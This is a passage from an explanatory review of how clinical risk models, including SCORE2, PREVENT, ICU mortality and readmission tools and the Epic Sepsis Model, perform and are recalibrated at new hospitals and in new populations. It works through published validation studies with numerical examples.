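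| PREVENT, 2023 | 3.3 million people in US cohorts and health records | Cardiovascular disease, including heart failure |

A person's estimated risk depends on the average risk in the population and on how much each risk factor raises or lowers it. According to van Daalen and colleagues, the relative effects of smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol are similar across countries and periods, while average risk varies widely. Different scores therefore tend to rank people similarly but give them different probabilities.

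### Too many predicted events

Damen, Pajouheshnia and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations*, reviewed 112 validations of two versions of the Framingham score and the Pooled Cohort Equations. On average, all three scores overestimated risk. The pooled ratio of observed to expected events ranged from 0.58 for men scored with either Framingham version to 0.79 for women scored with the 2002 version. At a ratio of 0.58, a score predicts 172 events for every 100 that occur.

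The scores overestimated risk more in Europe than in the United States, although few validations allowed that comparison. In some Chinese and Korean groups, the Pooled Cohort Equations predicted too few events. Damen and colleagues suspect that better treatment explains much of the overestimation, because the scores rely partly on data from the 1970s, before statins. They expected the error to grow over the years but could not confirm this statistically. Some validation studies may also have missed events.

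The calibration slope was close to 1 for both Framingham versions and the men's Pooled Cohort Equations, so their main error was in the baseline risk. The slope for the women's equations was about 0.8. These coefficients seem to have transferred better to the general population than the prevention models' coefficients did to trial participants, where the median slope was 0.62. When researchers updated a score, a new baseline or a common multiplier often corrected most of the error, and refitting every coefficient added little.

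Damen and colleagues also estimated how often the error would matter at the US treatment threshold of 7.5%. About 17% of people were in groups whose average predicted risk was above the threshold but whose observed risk was below it. Only 1% were in groups with the opposite error.

### Recalibrating SCORE2 without patient records

The SCORE2 working group and ESC Cardiovascular Risk Collaboration (2021), in *SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms*, built recalibration into the score from the start. The procedure has five steps:

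1. Estimate the relative effects of age, smoking, systolic blood pressure, and total and HDL cholesterol, separately for men and women. The 45 cohorts supplied 30,121 cardiovascular events for this. The models treat death from another cause as a competing event, because someone who dies of cancer can no longer have a heart attack.
2. Group countries by their yearly cardiovascular deaths per 100,000 people, adjusted for age and sex. The risk is low below 100, moderate from 100 to 149, high from 150 to 299 and very high from 300.
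3. Convert deaths into events. For each age group and sex, multiply the death rate by the ratio of all first events to deaths, which comes from registries and cohorts covering 10.8 million people. If 200 in 100,000 men die each year and the ratio is 3, about 600 have an event, which amounts to roughly 6% over ten years.
4. Enter the region's average blood pressure, cholesterol and other risk factors for each age group and sex into the original model, to find the risk it predicts there.
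5. Fit a line relating the expected risks from step 3 to the predicted risks from step 4 across the age groups. Its constant, a, and slope, b, are the two rescaling parameters for that sex and region.

The line uses a logarithmic scale suited to survival models:

ln(−ln(1 − recalibrated risk)) = a + b × ln(−ln(1 − original risk))

For small risks, this scale is almost the same as the log-odds scale, so a and b serve the same purpose as the constant and multiplier in logistic recalibration. But they are fitted to a few group averages instead of individual outcomes.

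Take a 50-year-old man who smokes. His total cholesterol is 5.5 mmol/L, of which 1.3 is HDL, and his systolic pressure is 140 mmHg. Before recalibration, the model gives him a risk of 4.95%.

| | Low-risk country | Very-high-risk country |
|---|---|---|
| Original risk on the logarithmic scale | −2.98 | −2.98 |
| a, for men | −0.57 | 0.58 |
| b, for men | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| a + b × (−2.98) | −2.80 | −1.89 |
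| Recalibrated ten-year risk | 5.9% | 14.0% |

The difference can change his treatment. *Systematic Coronary Risk Evaluation 2 (SCORE2)*, a page on the medical calculator website MDCalc, summarizes the 2025 European guideline update. Under the update, a SCORE2 risk from 2% to just under 10% is moderate, and one from 10% to just under 20% is high. If the man's LDL cholesterol is still 3.4 mmol/L after he has changed his diet and habits, his doctor should consider a drug if he lives in the low-risk country, while the guideline firmly recommends one if he lives in the very-high-risk country.

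The working group simulated the effect on whole populations aged 40 to 69. In the low-risk region, 3.4% of men had a risk above 10%, compared with 51% in the very-high-risk region. For women, the shares were 0.1% and 32%.

### What regional averages cannot establish

The parameter b is estimated from how risk rises between age groups, but it rescales the effect of every predictor. With b at 0.75, a factor that doubles the event rate in the original model raises it by only 68% after recalibration. Group averages are not enough to determine whether smoking has a weaker effect in low-risk countries. Recalibrating to these averages can correct the average risk at each age and still leave errors for smokers and non-smokers of the same age.

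The evidence is also weakest for very-high-risk countries, where the adjustment is largest. The SCORE2 working group had no suitable data on the ratio of events to deaths in these countries, so it used the ratios from high-risk ones. It compared the recalibrated predictions with national event rates from five countries, all in the low- or moderate-risk regions. In tests on 25 further cohorts, the C-statistic ranged from 0.67 to 0.81, and it was 0.67 in both Lithuania and Russia, the only very-high-risk countries tested.

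*Beyond SCORE2* (2026), a review of the score's use in Romania, objects that a person's estimated risk depends on their country of residence and ignores differences within the country. A region's death rate partly reflects causes that the score does not measure, such as poverty and access to treatment. Including the death rate should improve the average prediction, but it makes predictions too high for some residents and too low for others. The working group says that countries, or regions within them, can recalibrate the score again using their own figures by age and sex.

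Hageman, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk prediction of cardiovascular disease in the Asia-Pacific region*, used the same method and death-rate cutoffs outside Europe. They compared the European coefficients by eye with coefficients fitted to several Asian cohorts, saw no substantial differences, and kept the European ones. The pooled C-statistic was 0.71 in data on 9.6 million people, but individual cohorts ranged from 0.61 to 0.84. Recalibration could hardly have changed these figures, because the C-statistic depends only on how the model ranks people by risk.

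### Three scores in UK Biobank

Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues (2026), in *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison*, tested PREVENT, SCORE2 and QRISK3 on the same people from UK Biobank, a study that recruited about 500,000 British volunteers between 2006 and 2010. The main comparison covered 170,613 women and 132,057 men with complete data. The researchers tested each score against its own definition of cardiovascular disease and against the other two scores' definitions.

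| Score, tested on its own outcome | Women with an event | Men with an event | AUC, women | AUC, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRISK3 | 4.2% | 8.5% | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| SCORE2 | 1.6% | 3.7% | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| PREVENT | 1.9% | 4.2% | 0.74 | 0.69 |

Across all nine combinations of score and outcome, the AUC was between 0.71 and 0.75 in women and between 0.68 and 0.69 in men. The scores mostly overestimated risk, especially in older people and those with high blood pressure. SCORE2 only slightly overestimated the risk of the outcome it was built to predict.

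Kastrati and colleagues also fitted straight lines of observed against predicted risk, with slopes from 0.10 to 0.68. These slopes differ from the usual log-odds slopes and probably exaggerate the error for most participants. For example, QRISK3's line for women gives an observed risk of 7.0% at a predicted risk of zero, although only 4.2% of the women had an event. Small groups of high-risk people probably had too much influence on the fit.

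The narrow age range, roughly 40 to 69, helps explain the modest AUCs, since people of similar age are harder to rank by risk. QRISK3 had an AUC of 0.86 for men in its developers' validation, which used general practice patients aged 25 to 84. The age range does not explain the overestimation, because predictions that are correct for 60-year-olds stay correct when the youngest and oldest people are excluded.

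Some of the miscalibration arises because the scores define their outcomes differently. The same women had 2.7 times as many events under QRISK3's definition as under SCORE2's. QRISK3 was therefore bound to predict too many events when tested on SCORE2's outcome, and SCORE2 did predict too few on QRISK3's. PREVENT appeared best calibrated on QRISK3's outcome, which it was not designed to predict. This is not evidence that PREVENT was accurate, because the extra events counted under QRISK3's broader definition largely offset PREVENT's overestimation. Differences in definition cannot explain why QRISK3 and PREVENT also overestimated their own outcomes.

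The most likely remaining explanation is that people who volunteer for a long health study are healthier than others with the same age, blood pressure and cholesterol. Preventive treatment during the ten years may also have reduced events, particularly among older participants. Part of the gap between predicted and observed risk grows with age simply because older people have higher predicted risks. If 30% fewer people have events than predicted at every age, the gap is 0.6 percentage points where the prediction is 2% and 3 points where it is 10%.

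UK Biobank had also supplied data for developing SCORE2, which could have made that score look better than it was. Kastrati and colleagues repeated the test with coefficients estimated without UK Biobank, and the results were similar.

### Whether to recalibrate to volunteers

Kastrati and colleagues conclude that the scores overestimate risk in the general population and that recalibration may be worthwhile. Their data do not support the first claim, because UK Biobank does not represent the general population. van Daalen and colleagues argue that a calibration test is relevant only if its participants represent the people doctors will assess. Hageman and colleagues accordingly checked calibration only in cohorts they considered approximately representative of a country.

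Recalibrating to UK Biobank could therefore do harm. Suppose volunteers have 30% fewer events than other people with the same risk factors. A score recalibrated to them would predict a risk of about 8.4% for an ordinary patient whose true risk is 12%, moving that patient from SCORE2's high-risk category to its moderate one. The recalibrated score would suit a study that recruited similar volunteers, but not a general practice.

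*Development of an Australian cardiovascular disease mortality risk score* (2017) describes a model of cardiovascular death that was fitted to cohort data and then recalibrated to national statistics. Recalibration tripled the predicted risk for an average man, which suggests that the cohorts were much healthier than the national population.

SCORE2 performed differently in a representative British database of general practice records than in UK Biobank. The working group compared it with its predecessor, SCORE, in this database and found that SCORE2 avoided the older score's overestimation of risk. The test was not fully independent, because the same database had helped to supply the ratios of events to deaths, but it is still more relevant to ordinary patients than a test on volunteers.

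A risk score's error can differ even between two cohorts in the same country. *Recalibration of the ACC/AHA Risk Score in Two Population-Based German Cohorts* (2016) found that the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated risk by 37% in one cohort and 66% in the other. After recalibration, the predictions were 8% too low in the first cohort and 12% too high in the second.

### Recalibration in China and Singapore

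In *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used individual outcomes for 79,497 people in the Kailuan community in northern China. They fitted the updates to data from 60% of these people and tested them on the other 40%, so the updates didn't have the advantage, as Gulati and colleagues' did, of being tested on the same data they were fitted to. The table gives the results for men, and its figures for the original scores come from the whole cohort.

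| Score and update | Observed/expected events | Calibration slope | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Cohort Equations, original | 0.65 | 0.65 | 3.6 |
| New baseline and risk-factor averages | 0.98 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| New baseline and common multiplier | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.3 |
| PREVENT, original | 1.29 | 0.83 | 1.6 |
| Intercept recalibration | 1.06 | 0.83 | 0.7 |
| Logistic recalibration | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.6 |

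The original Pooled Cohort Equations predicted too many events, and PREVENT predicted too few. A new baseline corrected most of the average error in both, but the Pooled Cohort Equations also needed a multiplier because their predictions were too extreme. For decisions about statins in men, recalibration increased the net benefit of the Pooled Cohort Equations but did not significantly change that of PREVENT.

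A score developed in the same country can need recalibration too. China-PAR, built from Chinese cohorts, predicted nearly twice as many events as occurred among the Kailuan women. Li and colleagues cite a study in Yinzhou, in southeastern China, where the score predicted too few. *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction models in the Chinese population* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found an almost perfect pooled ratio of observed to expected events, 0.99, for men. But the expected range for that ratio in a new Chinese population was 0.57 to 1.70, so a single national correction could leave large local errors.

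The accuracy of a recalibrated score can also differ between ethnic groups within a country. In *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* (2026), recalibrating the Pooled Cohort Equations for Singapore improved predictions for every ethnic group in one cohort. In a second cohort, the recalibrated equations predicted risk better than the originals but were still inaccurate for Chinese men and women and for Malay women.

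### Who qualifies for treatment

Li and colleagues measured net benefit but did not count how many people would gain or lose eligibility for statins. Other recent studies compare eligibility under different scores, but those scores also predict different outcomes, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of calibration. *Clinically Relevant Discordance Between SCORE2 and REGICOR in Spanish Workers* (2026) found that SCORE2 put substantially more workers in the high-risk category than REGICOR, a score for coronary events. SCORE2 also predicts strokes, so its probabilities should be higher even if both scores are perfectly calibrated. *Statins for primary prevention of cardiovascular disease in Germany* (2025) makes a similar point about the original SCORE, which predicted only deaths and usually gave risks less than half those from the Pooled Cohort Equations.

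Replacing a score that overestimates risk with an accurate one, while keeping the old treatment threshold, can sharply reduce the number of people treated. If a score predicts 50% more events than occur, people at its 7.5% threshold have a true risk of about 5%. A correctly calibrated score with the same threshold would exclude everyone whose true risk lies between 5% and 7.5%. MDCalc cites a modelling study in which using PREVENT with the previous rules could reduce the number of US adults eligible for cholesterol or blood pressure drugs. The 2026 US cholesterol guideline partly compensates by setting lower thresholds for PREVENT, but no prospective study has established which thresholds are best.

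## Death and readmission predictions in intensive care units

Staff in an intensive care unit (ICU) know within days or weeks whether a patient has died or been readmitted, whereas testing a ten-year heart-risk score takes ten years of follow-up. A hospital can therefore collect enough ICU outcomes to recalibrate a model fairly quickly, and a large hospital can train its own. Each hospital has to decide whether it has enough patients to train a new model or only enough to recalibrate an existing one.

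Much of the evidence comes from two US databases. eICU covers about 200 hospitals that belonged to one remote-monitoring programme in 2014 and 2015. MIMIC covers many years at a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

### Mortality models moved among US hospitals

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, analysed 70,126 eICU stays at 179 hospitals. Their models predicted death in hospital from 14 variables recorded in the first 24 hours: age, whether the patient had come for planned surgery, and 12 vital signs and laboratory values. To test how well a model trained at one hospital worked at another, they used only the ten hospitals with the most stays. They trained a logistic regression at one hospital, tested it at the others, and repeated this with 100 random samples. Each sample had 1,631 stays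 so that differences in hospital size would not affect the results.

They defined the generalization gap as a performance measure's value at the new hospital minus its value in held-out patients at the original one. If the AUC is 0.82 at the original hospital and 0.80 at the new one, the gap is −0.02. They also grouped the hospitals into four US regions and applied models from one region to patients in another.

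| | Between hospitals (1,631 stays each) | Between regions (5,000 stays each) |
|---|---|---|
| Median AUC at the new site | 0.801 | 0.804 |
| Median gap in AUC | −0.018 | −0.001 |
| Middle half of AUC gaps | −0.065 to 0.032 | −0.017 to 0.016 |
| Median calibration slope at the new site | 0.853 | 0.968 |
| Median gap in slope | −0.074 | −0.008 |
| Middle half of slope gaps | −0.279 to 0.121 | −0.081 to 0.075 |

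The AUC typically fell only slightly when a model was moved to another hospital, but it fell by at least 0.065 in a quarter of the moves and rose by at least 0.032 in another quarter. Some of this spread is chance, because each sample of held-out patients from the model's original hospital had only about 163 people, which means 6 to 15 deaths at typical death rates of 4% to 9%.

Moving the models to a new hospital caused only part of the excess spread in their predictions. The median calibration slope at the new hospital was 0.853 and the median gap was −0.074, so the slope at the original hospital must typically have been about 0.93. The ideal slope is 1, so roughly half of the excess spread was already present at the original hospital, probably because of overfitting. Singh and colleagues credit the better results between regions to pooling hospitals, but the regional models also had three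 times as many training patients, which would reduce overfitting by itself.

Models trained at hospital 73, which had the most stays in the database, did much worse at other hospitals. AUC fell by a median of 0.087 and calibration slope by a median of 0.312. Hospital 73 had a much lower death rate than the others, so a sample of 1,631 stays contained fewer deaths to train on.

To find out which differences between hospitals mattered, Singh and colleagues used an algorithm that infers possible causal links from statistical dependence. The algorithm linked the hospital directly to age, race, three of the six vital signs and three of the six laboratory values. The other variables differed between hospitals only because these did. A hospital's region, size and teaching status accounted for some but not all of the variation.

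This analysis identifies what differed between hospitals, but not what made the models less accurate. The overall difference between two hospitals' data was only weakly correlated with the generalization gap, so a hospital could not have used that difference to predict how well a model would work there.

The AUC and slope also hid differences between racial groups. The share of deaths that a model missed typically differed by 9 percentage points between Black, Hispanic and Asian patients and all other patients. Which group had the higher share depended on the pair of hospitals.

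### Recalibrating a model or training a new one

In *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) asked how many local patients a hospital needs before its own model predicts better than one developed elsewhere. They used 50,106 eICU stays at 46 hospitals and 82 predictors from around the first day in intensive care. They trained a logistic regression on half of the data and tested it at the hospitals they had left out.

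In cross-validation on the training hospitals, the AUC was 0.854 and the ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.998. At individual new hospitals, the AUC ranged from 0.688 to 0.933 and the ratio from 0.56 to 1.43, which means the model predicted 79% more deaths than occurred at one hospital and 30% fewer at another. Some of this variation is due to chance, because the smallest hospitals had only about 500 stays. Rescaling each hospital's variables by their local mean and standard deviation, a simple form of feature alignment, made no noticeable difference.

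Johnson and colleagues then set aside 500 patients for testing from hospital 73, the largest in their test set. They drew local samples that grew by 200 patients at a time, and used each one to update the imported model by logistic recalibration and to train a new model from scratch.

| Method | Numbers to estimate | AUC with 200 local patients | AUC with 2,400 local patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate the imported model | 2 | 0.849 | 0.849 |
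| Train a local model | More than 80 | 0.614 | 0.796 |

Recalibration cannot change a model's AUC, and the imported model's AUC remained higher than the local model's, even after the local model had been fitted to 2,400 patients. The same pattern appeared at two other hospitals. The imported model also predicted a reasonable number of deaths from the start. If 5% of patients die, a sample of 200 contains ten deaths, far too few to estimate more than 80 coefficients, and a sample of 2,400 contains only 120.

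At first, the local model predicted the wrong total number of deaths, though it is unclear whether the total was too high or too low. Johnson and colleagues write that the model predicted too many deaths, but they report a ratio above 1, which by their definition means it predicted too few.

A careful hospital would also want more than 200 patients for recalibration. The published curves are averages over 50 random reshufflings of the data, whereas a hospital recalibrates once. If 20 of its 200 patients die, chance alone could make the corrected odds too high or too low by a factor of about 1.6. With 2,400 patients and the same death rate, that factor falls to about 1.14.

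### A readmission model at a second Dutch hospital

Pacmed Critical is a commercial tool meant to help doctors decide when to move patients from intensive care to an ordinary ward. It estimates the risk that a patient will die or return to intensive care within seven days of the move. Its developers trained it on records from a single hospital, Amsterdam University Medical Center, so it lacked the imported model's advantage of coming from many hospitals. It uses the same kind of decision-tree model as ARMD-Predict and had an AUC of 0.78 at the Amsterdam hospital.

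de Hond, Kant and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, tested the tool at Leiden University Medical Center. Of 10,052 admissions there between 2011 and 2019, 577 (5.7%) ended in readmission or death within a week. Patients at the two hospitals were similar in age, sex and body mass index. Leiden had more planned surgery, and its staff recorded some measurements, such as the Glasgow Coma Scale for consciousness, at a different rate.

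The original model had an AUC of 0.72 (95% interval 0.67 to 0.76) on Leiden patients from 2018 and 2019. Retraining on Leiden data from 2011 to 2015 raised it to 0.79 (0.76 to 0.82). Adding data from 2016 and 2017 left it at 0.79, and a final version trained on all the years also had an AUC of 0.79 in cross-validation. If admissions were spread evenly over time, the first retraining used about 5,600 admissions, with about 320 readmissions or deaths. That was evidently enough data to improve the model, although a smaller sample might have worked too.

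Retraining at Leiden re-estimated the effect of each predictor and also added predictors related to the severity of illness and the patient's medical specialty. De Hond and colleagues did not measure how much the new predictors contributed. The result is compatible with the one from hospital 73, because Leiden had more than twice as many local patients, better-suited predictors and a weaker imported model to improve on.

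The tool was already certified for sale in the European Union. De Hond and colleagues point out that neither European certification nor US approval required a test at another hospital.

### Isotonic regression

The Leiden predictions also needed recalibration. Before recalibration, the retrained models' predictions were too extreme (calibration slopes below 1) and too low overall (intercepts above 0). The average gap between predicted and observed rates in groups of patients was about 0.02, roughly a third of the average risk.

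Logistic recalibration assumes that a straight line on the log-odds scale can correct the predictions. Isotonic regression assumes only that the true risk never falls as the score rises. It sorts patients by score and starts with each patient's outcome, 1 for an event and 0 for none. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it merges the two and replaces both with their average, repeating this until the values never decrease.

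| Original prediction | Outcome | Prediction after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 1 | 33% |
| 15% | 0 | 33% |
| 20% | 0 | 33% |
| 30% | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 80% | 1 | 100% |

The third patient had an event and the fourth did not, so the procedure gives both a prediction of 50%. That is still higher than the fifth patient's 0, so it averages all three, giving each a prediction of one in three. The new predictions add up to three events, the number that occurred, while the original ones added up to 2.1. A future patient gets the prediction for the step their score falls on.

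The example also shows why the method needs more data than logistic recalibration does. The outcomes of one or two patients are too little evidence for predicting that another patient's risk is 0% or 100%. With many patients, each step averages over a large group, and the method can correct errors that a single slope and intercept would miss.

After isotonic regression, the four versions tested at Leiden had slopes between 0.95 and 1.02 and intercepts between −0.09 and 0.07, and the average gap fell to 0.01. De Hond and colleagues probably fitted the isotonic regression to patients outside the test set, because fitting it to the test patients would have made the slopes almost exactly 1 and the intercepts almost exactly 0. The original Amsterdam model was then as well calibrated as the retrained ones, with a slope of 1.0, but its AUC was still 0.72.

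Both models in that comparison were recalibrated, so the difference in their net benefit reflects the retrained model's better ranking of patients. At a 5% threshold, net benefit was 0.035 for the retrained model and about 0.03 for the original. The difference is equivalent to identifying about five more patients per 1,000 discharges who would die or be readmitted, with no extra false alarms. De Hond and colleagues describe the 0.035 as a reduction of 3.5 percentage points in readmissions and deaths, but that would follow only if keeping a flagged patient in intensive care always prevented the event.

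A model recalibrated at its original hospital may still need recalibration at a new one. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes a mortality model trained and recalibrated on MIMIC patients. In eICU, its average prediction was nearly right, with an intercept of −0.08, but its calibration slope was 0.72, which means its predictions were too extreme. Among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, 62% to 67% died in the MIMIC tests and 48% died in eICU.

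### When ordering a test becomes a predictor

In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) offer a clue to why the Dutch tool is less accurate at other hospitals. They trained separate versions at Amsterdam University Medical Center and two large teaching hospitals, OLVG and Maasstad, with 44,837 patients in all. On the university hospital's patients, its own version had an AUC of 0.765, compared with 0.705 for the OLVG version and 0.697 for the Maasstad version. A version trained on data from both teaching hospitals reached only 0.711.

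The most influential predictor in the university hospital's version was whether anyone had measured creatine kinase-MB, an enzyme released by damaged heart muscle. The researchers used only whether the test had been done, not its result, because hospitals reported results in different ways. When they excluded cardiac surgery patients, the most important predictors became albumin, heart rate and oxygen therapy. Among the remaining patients, the home version's lead over the others was only 0.012 to 0.021.

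The test probably served as a marker for cardiac surgery. Cardiac surgery patients enter and leave intensive care on a fixed local schedule, and only 2.2% of them died or returned within a week, compared with 9.2% of other patients. Maasstad performs no cardiac surgery. OLVG does, but mostly with less invasive techniques, and 4.3% of its cardiac patients died or returned.

Such a predictor can fail even when the patients are identical. In an invented example, doctors at Hospital A order a lactate test for the 20% of patients who worry them. Of these, 30% die, compared with 5% of the rest, so overall mortality is 10%. A model that knows only whether a doctor ordered the test has an AUC of 0.72, because the order reflects the doctors' judgement. Hospital B has the same patients and the same mortality, but nurses there take a lactate sample from everyone on arrival. The model now predicts a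 30% risk for every patient, three times the true average, and its AUC is 0.5. Intercept recalibration would lower the average prediction to 10%, but it would not improve the AUC, because the record no longer shows which patients looked ill.

A practice that applies to only some patients also causes errors that multiplying every patient's odds by the same number cannot correct. The OLVG version predicted an average risk of 10.0% at the university hospital, where the observed rate was 5.9%. The third column below shows the approximate effect of multiplying all the odds by 0.56 to match the observed rate.

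| Patients at the university hospital | OLVG version's prediction | After matching the overall rate | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac surgery | 8.5% | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| All others | 11.3% | 6.7% | 9.2% |
| Everyone | 10.0% | 5.9% | 5.9% |

After the correction, the average predicted risk is right, but the predicted risk for cardiac patients is still more than twice the actual risk, and the predicted risk for the other patients is now too low. Dam and colleagues conclude that a hospital has to check calibration separately in such groups.

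### Measurement patterns in 204 hospitals

In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) tested whether knowing when and how often staff take measurements improves predictions of death in hospital. The models used data from the first 48 hours in intensive care. The simplest used mainly the latest measurements, a second added trends and variability, and a third added how often and when staff had taken each measurement. Pike trained them on 7,762 patients from the Boston hospital, then tested them on 21,682 later patients there and on 43,878 eICU patients at 204 hospitals.

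| Predictors | AUC, later patients at the same hospital | AUC, eICU hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Plus trends and variability | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Plus timing and frequency of measurements | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends in blood pressure or creatinine improved the predictions everywhere, but the timing and frequency of measurements helped only at the original hospital. When Pike gave every eICU hospital equal weight, adding timing and frequency made predictions slightly but significantly worse on average, and improved them at 48% of the hospitals.

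Measurement patterns were still informative in eICU. Models trained on eICU patients benefited from them both at eICU hospitals left out of training and in Boston. This held even when Pike cut the eICU training group to 7,762 patients, so the number of patients does not explain it. A model trained at many hospitals may learn which patterns reflect clinicians' concern about a patient in most places, whereas a model trained at one hospital cannot distinguish these from that hospital's routines. Pike cautions that the databases also differ in their patients and definitions, so the diversity of hospitals is a plausible but unproven explanation.

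Pike also deleted measurements from eICU records to imitate hospitals that measure less, and compared ways of adapting the models using log loss. To calculate log loss, take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each patient's outcome, then average over patients. For a patient who died, a predicted death risk of 20% gives 1.61 and a predicted risk of 40% gives 0.92, so lower is better. The table shows how much log loss changed when the models included measurement patterns, with negative values meaning that the patterns helped.

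| Records at the new site | No update | Logistic recalibration | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of measurements kept | −0.001 | −0.002 | −0.004 |
| A quarter kept | +0.005 | 0.000 | −0.004 |
| Last 12 hours missing | +0.018 | +0.008 | not reported |

Recalibration removed the harm when measurements were missing at random, but only part of it when the most recent ones were missing. Retraining on similarly sparse records made the patterns useful again. The retrained models did worse on complete records, so a hospital that later started measuring more often would have to retrain again. In real hospitals, measurements are not missing at random, because staff measure the sickest patients most often.

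### Small diagnosis groups

Even a large hospital has few patients with any one rare condition. Xu, Maity and Dubin (2025), in *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning*, divided eICU patients into 17 diagnosis groups, from 596 patients with gastrointestinal obstruction to 8,512 with sepsis. Their method first fits a model to all the patients together. It then keeps that model's linear predictor, LP, and estimates a correction for each group:

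new log-odds = LP + d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + … + dₖxₖ

A penalty on the size of the corrections sets most of them to zero, keeping only those that the group's data clearly support. The method therefore lies between logistic recalibration and local refitting. It could also adapt a model to a small hospital.

In one group with 954 patients and 75 deaths, a regression trained on that group alone had an AUC of 0.81. The model trained on all patients had an AUC of 0.84, as did its corrected version. For sepsis, the AUCs were 0.83, 0.83 and 0.84, in the same order. Nearly all the gain in the small group came from using all patients' data, and the corrections barely improved how well the model ranked patients by risk.

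Xu and colleagues report better calibration with the corrections, but they recalibrated the corrected models separately within each diagnosis group and the general model only once, on all the patients. Recalibrating the general model within each group might have improved its calibration about as much. Their predictors also include the number of laboratory tests in the first day, chosen to reflect how intensively staff were treating the patient. The training and test patients came from the same hospitals, so the study could not show whether these counts reflect treatment intensity in the same way at other hospitals.

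The best use of local data may also depend on how much there is. *Evaluating Deep Learning Sepsis Prediction Models in ICUs Under Distribution Shift* compared several ways to update neural networks, using 216,536 stays from eICU, MIMIC and a Swiss hospital. With fewer than 8,000 local stays, or more than 32,000, retraining and training on the merged old and new data worked best. Between those sizes, feature alignment using local outcomes worked best. Fine-tuning an existing network did worse than these methods at every size. The leading methods performed similarly, however. In the middle range, the AUC was 0.720 with alignment, 0.719 with retraining and 0.712 with merged data, so a hospital would lose little by choosing whichever of the three it could carry out most reliably.

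## A commercial sepsis alert at hospitals that did not build it

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague, so many hospitals use software that estimates each patient's risk and alerts staff when it is high. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released one of the most widely used programs, the Epic Sepsis Model, in 2018.

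The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is a logistic regression with the same coefficients at every hospital. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters. It recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

### The first version at Michigan

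The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a 2021 test by Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues. They analysed 38,455 stays at the university's hospital in 2018 and 2019, using a definition of sepsis close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. The tool's AUC was 0.63. The table shows the results for alerts at a score of 6 or higher, a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

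| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Even if staff responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they responded every time the score exceeded 6, they would have had to examine 109 to find one with sepsis in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

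Sepsis occurred in 12% of stays with an alert and 5% of stays without one, a difference that recalibration could not have increased.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It said doctors and nurses on the wards would use a higher one, and that each hospital must tune the alert before using it. It also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

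A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have missed even more than 67% of cases, and changing the threshold does not change the AUC of 0.63. The 183 patients, who had sepsis but did not receive antibiotics promptly, amount to one for every 38 stays with an alert. Whether that rate justifies the alerts depends on how much work each one causes.

Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked the system to lower mortality from sepsis. Such evidence is hard to interpret. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) discusses a before-and-after study in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced the alert. That study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who had become more attentive to sepsis may have diagnosed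 milder cases, which would lower mortality among diagnosed patients even if the alert prevented no deaths.

### Predictions made after doctors had acted

Singh said that Epic's analysis measured something different and was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and set its onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore predicted sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it. The fall in AUC at Michigan combines the effects of different patients, a different definition of sepsis and a different way of timing its onset, so it does not show how much each contributed.

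A later study at the same hospital varied only the timing. Researchers analysed the model's existing scores for 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

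The first fall is partly unavoidable, because patients who already have sepsis look sicker and are easier to identify. The second is more damaging, because doctors order a blood culture when they suspect a serious infection, and before that point the model ranked patients hardly better than chance.

As an invented example, suppose doctors order antibiotics for 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of other patients. A model whose only input is the antibiotic order has an AUC of 0.85. Before the orders, every patient has the same score and the AUC is 0.5. The model could be perfectly calibrated both before and after the orders and still give doctors no new information. Refitting its coefficient would not help, because the problem is the choice of predictor and when the model uses it.

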